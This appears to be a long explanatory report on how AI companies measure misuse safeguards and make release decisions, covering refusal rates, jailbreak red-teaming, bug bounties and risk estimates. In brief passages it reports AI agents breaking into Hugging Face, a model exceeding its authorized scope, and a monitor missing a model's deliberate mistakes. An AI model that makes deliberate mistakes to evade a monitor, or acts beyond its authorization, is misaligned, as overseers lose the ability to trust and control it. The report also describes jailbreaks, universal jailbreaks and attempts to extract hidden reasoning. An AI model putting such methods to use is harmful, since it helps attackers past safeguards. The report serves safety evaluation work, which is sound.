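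Testing a model thousands of times on a long task is seldom practical. A shorter, easier task helps here too, because it is quicker to repeat and any upper limit on the model's success rate there also applies to the harder task. Scoring partial credit also helps, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way in every attempt is much less reassuring than one that never gets started, even though both have zero successes.

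### When models pass the easy tests

Once a model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer show that the model lacks the capability. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of its four biology tests for the High threshold, and OpenAI thinks two of them may be saturated. A test can be saturated at scores below 100%, because the answer key may be wrong or disputed for some questions.

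On the fourth test, which involves correcting faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 45% after the adjustment for refusals, below the warning level of 54%. That level is the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group with doctorates. A model that scores a little lower may still know far more than a novice, so OpenAI was right not to treat the result as decisive. A clear failure at something an attacker's helper must be able to do would have been enough by itself to rule out the High level.

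A company in this position can look for harder tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a progression from comparisons with older models, through tests of particular bottlenecks, to simulations of a large part of an attack. Each step brings the tasks closer to the harm, which limits what evaluators can safely ask a model to do. Until a harder test shows that the capability is absent, the company has to assume that the model has it. OpenAI assumes this about Astra, but says that further laboratory studies with volunteers might eventually change its conclusion.

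## How is the strength of safeguards against misuse measured?

When a company can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to show that its safeguards will stop attackers from using that capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first argument an "inability" safety case and the second a "control" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Because a control case relies on safeguards, the company has to find out how well they work.

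### What to measure at each layer

Because any safeguard sometimes fails, companies combine several in layers, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Each layer needs its own measures.

| Layer | What it does | What evaluators can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Share of harmful requests it refuses; share of harmless ones it wrongly refuses |
| Classifiers | Scan requests and answers, and block suspicious ones | Detection rate on harmful queries; false-alarm rate on harmless ones |
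| Account monitoring and bans | Look for patterns across a user's conversations | Harmful requests answered before a ban; effort needed to return; wrongful bans |
| Access limits | Reserve the riskiest abilities for approved customers | How often unsuitable applicants get approval |

Evaluators can also measure how many hours an expert needs to defeat a layer of safeguards, and how long the company takes to repair it. For example, before GPT-6.2 was released, SecureBio reported a weakness in the model's refusals, and OpenAI supplied a repaired version a week later.

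Testing each layer of safeguards separately doesn't show how well the layers work together. Suppose refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and a classifier stops 95%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But if every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusal training, 5% get through, ten times as many. Companies therefore need to test the whole system as well as its parts.

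### Refusal rates

SecureBio's BioTIER test contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. A good model should answer the harmless ones and refuse the high-risk ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol after its release to a limited group in June 2026. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts, using both trained refusals and separate filters.

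Both numbers are necessary, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the high-risk prompts and be useless. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly leaned towards answering. Its results also varied widely between subjects, which its average doesn't show. Before the release, a version with trained refusals but no filters declined outright to help with one of SecureBio's tasks, which was to evade the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

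A refusal rate measures how often a model declines harmful requests, but not how much the answers it does give help an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Under this scheme, a model that answers a third of harmful requests vaguely could be safer than one that answers a tenth of them precisely.

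After a refusal, attackers will also try other ways of asking, including jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold. These figures aren't comparable with the BioTIER results because the subject, requests and testers differed.

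The results of a safeguard test depend heavily on whether its attacks are old or new. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for tests that span several turns of conversation. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work. This can show whether an old weakness has returned, but the company may have trained the model to resist exactly those attacks. Unlike contamination in a capability test, such training makes a model look safer than it is.

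Adaptive tests avoid this problem by letting the attacker respond to each failure. One of OpenAI's adaptive tests had automated attackers try to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which someone could use to train a rival model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

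OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two and a half months later, according to thezvi, it disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both GPT-6.2 models. In response, OpenAI adjusted the boundary at which the models refuse high-risk requests. thezvi welcomes the plain disclosure but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

Moving the boundary is sensible because an attacker then has to shift the model's judgement further to get the same help. But that judgement isn't necessarily harder to shift, and the model may refuse more legitimate requests. The episode also shows that a company can't assume that a safeguard result for one version holds for the next, even when the newer model is more capable and better defended against another kind of attack.

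### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9 or 10 harmful queries and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. Although the classifier is accurate, most of its flags are false alarms because there are about a million harmless queries for every harmful one.

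False alarms do little harm if a flag only blocks an answer, because 99.9% of harmless queries still get through. But if the company wants to ban the user or call the police, acting on a single flag would almost always punish an innocent person. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take staff more than 830 hours a day, the work of over 100 people, to find 9 or 10 harmful queries.

A stricter setting would reduce the workload but miss more of the harmful queries. For example, it might cut false alarms to 1,000 a day but lower the detection rate to 70%, missing 3 of the 10 harmful queries. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

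Companies can instead run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged queries. If it clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, staff have about 100 harmless queries and 9 harmful ones left to review, roughly a day's work for one person. In practice, the second check would probably clear fewer harmless queries, because many of those that triggered the first alarm, such as a virologist's questions about an ordinary experiment, are likely to resemble harmful ones.

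Counting flags by account helps with this. Suppose the 10 million queries come from a million users who send 10 each, and that all 10 harmful queries come from one account. That account will get 9 or 10 flags in a day. If false alarms fell at random, an innocent account somewhere on the service would get three or more flags in a day only about once every eight days.

However, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. If 1,000 of the users are biologists and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their queries, about a dozen of them will get three or more flags each day. Staff can read a dozen users' conversations in full and perhaps check where they work, which they couldn't do for 10,000 separate queries. Reviewing users this way is much less useful if the 10 harmful queries come from 10 different people, or if one person can easily open new accounts. Identity checks make account evidence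 more reliable.

When evidence about an account leads OpenAI to consider it higher risk, its model Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from that account. OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitoring covers for such users. A tester with an ordinary account may therefore see a lower refusal rate than a user whom OpenAI already suspects.

Counts of blocked activity, like flags, need careful interpretation. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. That figure doesn't show how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful, or how much harmful activity got through. The safeguards may have caught more attackers, stopped more legitimate work, or both. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for legitimate users and gave them an easy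 way to retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### Setting up a red team

Automated tests can measure a model's refusal rate on thousands of prompts, but a company also needs to know what a determined person could achieve. NIST's Practice 4.2 lists what an exercise to red-team safeguards needs. In the hospital example, a developer might use such an exercise to learn whether the gang could get a model to help it move through a network.

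The developer could give the red team 20 tasks on a practice network, all of which the model can complete without safeguards. Any failure would then be due to the safeguards, not the model's lack of ability. NIST recommends choosing a measure of success in advance and holding the team accountable for the work. Here, the measure could be the number of tasks completed and the hours spent on each.

The team needs people skilled at attacking networks and people skilled at defeating a model's safeguards, because a group with only one of these skills might fail for lack of the other. NIST suggests waiving the terms of service and legal liability, which might otherwise deter the team from trying what a criminal would try. Clymer and colleagues would exclude anyone with shares in the company, since a shareholder could gain from a reassuring result.

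NIST asks developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary paid account to the model's code and parameters, and to find the lowest level at which the testing team succeeds. If the team fails with an ordinary account but succeeds with one reserved for approved security firms, the company's vetting of those firms becomes the most important safeguard. Anyone who has the parameters can usually remove the safeguards, so safeguards can't protect a model that people can download.

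The developer then has to compare the team's resources with the gang's. Five testers working full time for two weeks put in about 400 hours, while four criminals working for six months could put in about 4,000. NIST suggests adjusting for this gap, for example by giving testers extra access or smaller tasks. These adjustments make the results harder to interpret, because nobody knows exactly how many hours of a criminal's time one hour of assisted testing equals.

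Even if the team finds no jailbreaks, users may still find several after release. Suppose the team finds none in 400 hours, and that the chance of finding one is the same in every hour. The developer can then be 95% confident only that finding a jailbreak takes more than about 133 hours on average. If the true average were at that limit, 1,000 customers who each tried for an hour would find seven or eight jailbreaks in total.

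A customer who intends no harm could still publish a method that criminals then use. NIST therefore recommends considering what might become public, whether the developer would hear about it before everyone else, and how quickly it could fix the problem. It also warns that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for testing them are at an early stage.

### Paying outsiders to find weaknesses

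A bug bounty pays people outside the company for each weakness they report. It lets a company draw on far more people than it could hire, and can continue for as long as the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer whose safeguards include a jailbreak bounty. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to a level a lone attacker might pay.

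The market price of a jailbreak is a useful measure because it reflects what an attacker would have to pay. If a working jailbreak sells for $500, the safeguard gives little protection against someone with $500, even if it would take an expert 200 hours to defeat. But buying jailbreaks gives people an extra reason to find and sell them, and the seller may also sell the same jailbreak to someone else.

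Bounty results are harder to interpret than a hired team's because participants usually report only their successes. A month without reports could mean that 500 people tried hard and failed, or that hardly anyone thought the reward was worth the effort. To estimate how many hours an attack takes, the company needs to know how long the unsuccessful participants spent. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty could replace continuous red-teaming if the company designs it to match the rest of the evaluation, which would mean recording how many people tried and for how long.

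### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Knowing that a jailbreak takes 133 hours isn't enough for a company to decide whether it can release the model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of a paper by Clymer and colleagues, UK AISI asks which measures a company should use and what limits it should set for a given level of risk. The paper, by researchers at AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, addresses these questions with a worked safety case that combines the time safeguards add to an attack with estimates of how many attackers there are and how persistent they are.

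The example concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer already knows that its model would help these novices if it had no safeguards.

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Each member of a red team tries to get the model to fulfil these requests with its safeguards in place, and the developer records how many the model has fulfilled for that person after each hour of work. The developer then uses these records to estimate how long an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get the model to fulfil a given number of requests.

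Bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main exercise, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account, and this time sets the penalty. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

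The next step is to estimate the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* without the model and again with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds even with safeguards.

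In the calculation, safeguards increase the time that misuse takes. If a novice needs three months with an unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another three months, the novice needs six months to reach the same chance with the protected model. Anyone who would give up before six months has a lower chance.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year. Five of the attackers will spend three months and five will spend six, and the safeguards double the time everything takes.

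| | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 3 months | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance of success after 6 months | 0.4% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.065 |

The model would add 0.175 successes a year without safeguards, or about one every six years, and 0.04 with them, or one every 25 years. The safeguards remove 77% of the added risk, but the model would still add 400 expected deaths a year if each success killed 10,000 people. The developer has to compare that figure with a limit it set in advance.

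Safeguards can weaken after release, so the developer in the example keeps the red team working and gives it the money to buy jailbreaks that novices could afford. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method of getting a model to answer almost any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to make use of the model's help, so a response time of one month was short enough.

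### Where the estimate could go wrong

The number of attackers is probably the least certain figure in the calculation. If there are 20 attempts a year instead of the estimated 10, the added risk doubles, and no test of the model or its safeguards can reveal the error. Clymer and colleagues survey experts to estimate this number and how much time attackers are willing to spend. In the same kind of survey, experts greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the laboratory trial in Massachusetts.

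The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. This seems doubtful, since NIST lists the belief that a project is too difficult as one of the barriers that deter attackers. A widely publicized jailbreak could weaken that belief and lead more people to try.

The three-month margin depends on when the developer learns of the jailbreak. If it needs a month to respond, it has at most two months to notice the jailbreak. The developer would probably learn of a published method within days, but a small group that kept one private could use it for much longer. In that case, the safety case relies on the red team or a bounty finding the same weakness in time.

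Another assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model. Real attackers might instead look up easy facts elsewhere and spend all their evasion time on the one step where they are stuck. If that step takes only a few requests, the safeguards will delay them much less than the calculation implies. The assumption can also lead to an absurd result. If evasion takes long enough, the formula gives novices a lower chance of success with the protected model than with no model at all, although a real novice would stop using the model before then.

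Speed is a more serious problem for cyberattacks. The case assumes that an attacker needs weeks or months, giving the developer time to react, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats to future work. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for a successful run on AISI's hardened practice network. A gang with a working jailbreak could finish an attack of that length before the developer's daily update to its safeguards. The example therefore suits the slow laboratory work behind a biological weapon much better than cybersecurity, the one misuse category in which OpenAI has rated its models Critical.

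The safety case also requires the model to behave in tests as it will after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That is harder to accept after OpenAI's later experiment, in which a monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate mistakes. Clymer and colleagues also argued that a model was unlikely to have a motive to refuse novices in tests and then help them after release, and this reason still looks sound.

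Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They respond by erring on the side of caution at each step, but this can greatly overstate the risk. If a developer doubles each of five figures and then multiplies them together, the result is 32 times higher, and the developer may hold back a model that is safe enough.

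Even so, a rough calculation is more useful than a refusal rate alone. To make one, the developer has to write down how many attackers it expects and how quickly it can respond, and outsiders can then challenge those figures. The calculation also shows which errors matter. In the invented example, the protected model stays within a limit of 0.05 added successes a year with 12 attempts but exceeds it with 13. A developer that close to its limit would learn more from better information about attackers than from another thousand test prompts.

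## How do the results decide whether and how a model is released?

After testing a model's capabilities and safeguards, a company must judge how much risk remains, whether to accept it, and in what form to release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, the company would compare the risk with criteria it had set beforehand. AI companies seldom have criteria precise enough for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The decision therefore depends heavily on who makes it and which options they consider.

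### Who decides

At OpenAI, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. According to OpenAI's framework, the leadership can approve or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The leaders who make the decision are also responsible for revenue and release dates, and they review the evidence less closely than the group that advises them.

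The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, set up both the advisory group and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for each risk area reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

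The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Moving the specialists closer to the engineers may help, because engineers can more easily ignore warnings from a separate department. But somebody still has to combine the evidence, because a biology specialist may not notice that the account bans they rely on failed in a cybersecurity test. The advisory group could combine it if its members have time to study the details.

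Around the time of the reorganization, OpenAI also lost its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, who left in early July (Fortune, 2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It still slowed Astra in August, so somebody there had the authority to hold back a model, but the company hasn't said who made that decision.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe such a role in detail. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

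Outsiders rarely learn whether a decision was close. In one exception, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and had it write a review of a draft section of that report. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review described a decision to raise one risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company". The rating concerned harm that models might cause without being asked, but ratings of misuse risk could be just as contested.

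The February 2025 version of Google's framework left approval to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company frameworks they assessed don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores are based on published frameworks, so a company may have better procedures than the ones it was scored on, but outsiders can't hold it to unpublished procedures.

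### Options short of refusal

Companies rarely have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and not releasing it at all.

| Option | Effect on misuse risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives the company time to test and strengthen safeguards | Astra, August 2026 |
| Stronger safeguards | Reduces the harmful help that ordinary users can get | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Gives risky requests an older model's answer | Claude Fable 5 |
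| Vetted users only | Reduces the number of attackers with access | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Staged access | Starts with a few users and adds more later | Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| Internal use only | Leaves mainly the risks of theft and misuse by insiders | Anthropic's Model 2 |

A company may choose one of these options for reasons unrelated to misuse. Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi suggests that the model may be too specialized for general use or too dangerous, or that Anthropic may worry that releasing it would help rivals advance. Model 2 hasn't been through the full set of pre-release tests, so the lack of a planned release doesn't mean that it failed them.

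Anthropic combined these options when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is the more restricted version, and when its classifiers detect a request for cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. The approach extends Anthropic's earlier practice of exempting vetted users from some classifiers, which its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes.

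This arrangement lets a security company use the model's full abilities without Anthropic offering them to everyone. But Fable 5's low cyber scores come from tests in which nobody tried to hide a request's purpose. An attacker who got a request past the classifiers would receive an answer from the same model that powers Mythos 5. Fable 5's cyber risk therefore depends on how well the classifiers resist attack, which its cyber scores don't measure.

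### Allowing for error

A margin of safety is a buffer between the risk a company measures and the risk it accepts. In the earlier hypothetical, the developer would accept up to 0.05 added successes a year. If it thought its estimate might be too low by a factor of two, it could require the estimate to be below 0.025.

Companies can also build a safety margin into a safeguard. Anthropic sets its classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they also block some harmless and low-risk requests. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A fallback model makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, because users whose harmless requests trigger the classifier still get an answer from the fallback model.

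After release, legitimate users complain when a classifier blocks their work, but attackers who get through have good reason to keep quiet. A company that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, which reduces its safety margin. It needs new red-team results, as well as fewer complaints, to know whether it can loosen them safely.

Precautionary classification also allows for error, but at the stage when the company rates the model. OpenAI first treated a model as High without definitive evidence in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had been preparing for the High level in biology since at least June, when it set out plans for safeguards and expanded testing.

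The case for this approach rests on the difference in cost between the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has really crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of using the safeguards unnecessarily, and *H* the expected harm of omitting them when they are needed. Precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million in lost business and extra work, and leaving them off a model that has crossed the threshold would cause $2 billion in expected harm. The safeguards are then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Waiting for definitive evidence would therefore be a serious mistake.

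Precaution is more burdensome at higher thresholds, where *C* is larger. At the High level, OpenAI could turn on safeguards it had already prepared and release the model. At the Critical level, its framework also requires safeguards during development, so a precautionary rating can interrupt the company's research.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under OpenAI's approach to GPT-5, that much doubt might have been enough for a precautionary rating, but Anthropic relied on its best judgement and disclosed its doubts. In September, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and again noted "some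 uncertainty" in its assessment.

Anthropic's approach keeps the rating closer to what the company believes, so readers can tell a model that has probably crossed a threshold from one that might have. OpenAI's approach is safer if the company's best judgement is wrong, because the safeguards are already in place.

### Astra's 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

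The precautionary rating affected OpenAI's own work weeks before any customer could use Astra. OpenAI immediately paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included stronger protection against theft of the model. It also planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organizations.

OpenAI kept the largest training run for future versions of Astra on hold beyond the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It restarted the run on 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place.

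On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It based this on better refusals of cyber requests, stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts, and monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions by the model. It planned to give access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to customers of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. It warned other users that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

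OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ordinary versions refused advanced cyber requests. The Critical rating had changed how OpenAI developed Astra and who could use its riskiest abilities, but it had not ruled out a release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to sell a Critical model if it decides the safeguards are good enough.

That makes "sufficiently minimize" the most important phrase in the procedure, and OpenAI doesn't define it with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for leaving it very unclear how much assurance is enough. For example, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests had been 85% instead of 91.5%. OpenAI was still running a new wave of red-teaming on 1 September and had a team on call day and night to respond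 to new findings, so its decision relied partly on fixing weaknesses quickly after release.

OpenAI could have published a minimum standard for the evidence as a whole, such as the number of hours expert red-teamers must spend without finding a serious weakness. Defenders of the decision could point out that the safeguards had several layers and that a single required score would encourage the company to train for the test, but a standard for the evidence as a whole wouldn't require a single score. Without such a standard, the framework shows who judged the safeguards good enough and when, but not what would have led them to reject the safeguards.

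### Two Critical releases in twelve days

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorized work such as testing a client's defences and developing exploits. It planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, according to NDTV. On 17 November, it put GPT-6.2 on general sale, although it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity as well. (It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, not because of misuse risk.)

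PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, describes GPT-6.2 as having the cyber capabilities that OpenAI had just restricted to approved security teams. It concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. If OpenAI thought those capabilities were too risky for the public in early November, selling a comparable model to the public two weeks later looks inconsistent.

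OpenAI says ordinary users don't get those capabilities. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to help approved professionals exploit flaws, so it has to answer requests that the general models should refuse. OpenAI used safeguards to limit GPT-6.2's help with cybersecurity. The Critical rating describes what a model can do, but the release decision depends on the residual risk, which also reflects those safeguards and who the users are, so two models with the same rating can reasonably be released in different ways.

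That answer works in principle, but only if the public safeguards are very strong, because many more people can try to get past them. Suppose OpenAI approves 500 organizations for GPT-6 Cyber, and one of them misuses its access or lets a criminal steal it. Suppose also that 2,000 would-be attackers use the public model, and 2% of them get past its safeguards. The restricted release would then help one attacker, and the public release would help 40. The public safeguards would have to stop at least 1,999 of the 2,000 attackers for the public release to help as few as the restricted one.

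An attacker who gets past the safeguards once might get only part of what an approved customer gets, so this comparison could overstate the public model's risk. But the GPT-6.2 models' weaker resistance to jailbreaks wasn't reassuring, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how many attackers would get through. The difference in safeguards could justify the difference in access, but the public evidence doesn't show that it does.

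PYMNTS' advice to banks is sensible either way. A bank can't check how well OpenAI's safeguards work, and a single attacker with the model's full help could seriously harm the bank.

A company might also restrict a model at first to give defenders time to repair their systems. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers of the Linux kernel and proposed patches. But 12 days is a short head start, because maintainers have to check each patch and organizations then have to install it. A hospital that updates its servers every three months would probably still have the flaws when GPT-6.2 went on sale.

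### From biology tests to an accepted risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its argument about chemical and biological weapons can be set out as a chain of five claims:

1. The models may be able to help people make known weapons, so Anthropic acts as though they have crossed CB-1.
2. The models can't replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel weapon, so they have not crossed CB-2.
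3. Anthropic's safeguards block most of the dangerous help, and the company can repair serious jailbreaks before they lead to great harm.
4. The safeguards cover the routes by which an attacker could reach the models.
5. The risk that remains is low enough to accept.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acts as though its models have crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one. The claim that they have crossed CB-1 is cautious and needs little proof, since it leads Anthropic to apply safeguards.

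The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers make novel weapons, but it now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to TNW, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. On the same evidence, they might well have met the old one.

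The old wording, "significantly help", could apply to any model that saves a weapons scientist a few weeks, while the new wording, substitution for an expert, is clearer to test. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about excluding all others, such as a model that speeds up the work of experts an attacker already has. The timing is also a problem, since Anthropic relaxed the threshold as its models were getting close to it. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules but thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

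Like Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the argument about safeguards relies on both how hard it is to find a jailbreak and how quickly the developer can fix it. Anthropic devoted part of its February report to whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how quickly it could fix them.

The claim about coverage was false from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that CB-1 covers. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got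 a job as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search all the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly selected red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

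This is fairly good evidence that misuse was rare, but an attacker hired as a red-teamer could have gone unnoticed, because staff didn't read most of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 transcripts they did read came from that group, it could have contained 34 harmful ones, and the sample would still have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few staff perhaps a week, which seems a small effort for ruling this out.

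In another incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap in the classifiers increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that there were more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about, and it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The February assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms, so better biology tests or a stronger classifier wouldn't have prevented the original mistake.

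### Reasons to accept more risk

Some companies' policies also allow them to release a model even when its risk alone would be a reason not to. A company may consider the benefits of release, compare the model's risk with that of competitors' models, or reserve the right to continue when its safeguards are inadequate.

Anthropic's Risk Reports include a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier. Ignoring benefits would be unreasonable, since a model that helps Mozilla fix security flaws in Firefox prevents some attacks. But the company profits from the benefits it judges, while people who never use the model may suffer the harm. Some benefits, such as influence over the industry, are also very hard to measure. A sufficiently generous estimate of the benefits could justify even the 400 expected deaths a year that the protected model added in the earlier invented example.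 The company could prevent this by setting a limit on risk before it considers benefits.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its release decisions in response to competitors. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

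The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. The objection is that the least careful company then sets the standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. The rival might also withdraw or fix its model, but that would do much less good if OpenAI had already relaxed its own safeguards.

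In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, those with weaker protections will set the pace. Its Risk Reports now include recommendations for the whole industry alongside the company's own measures.

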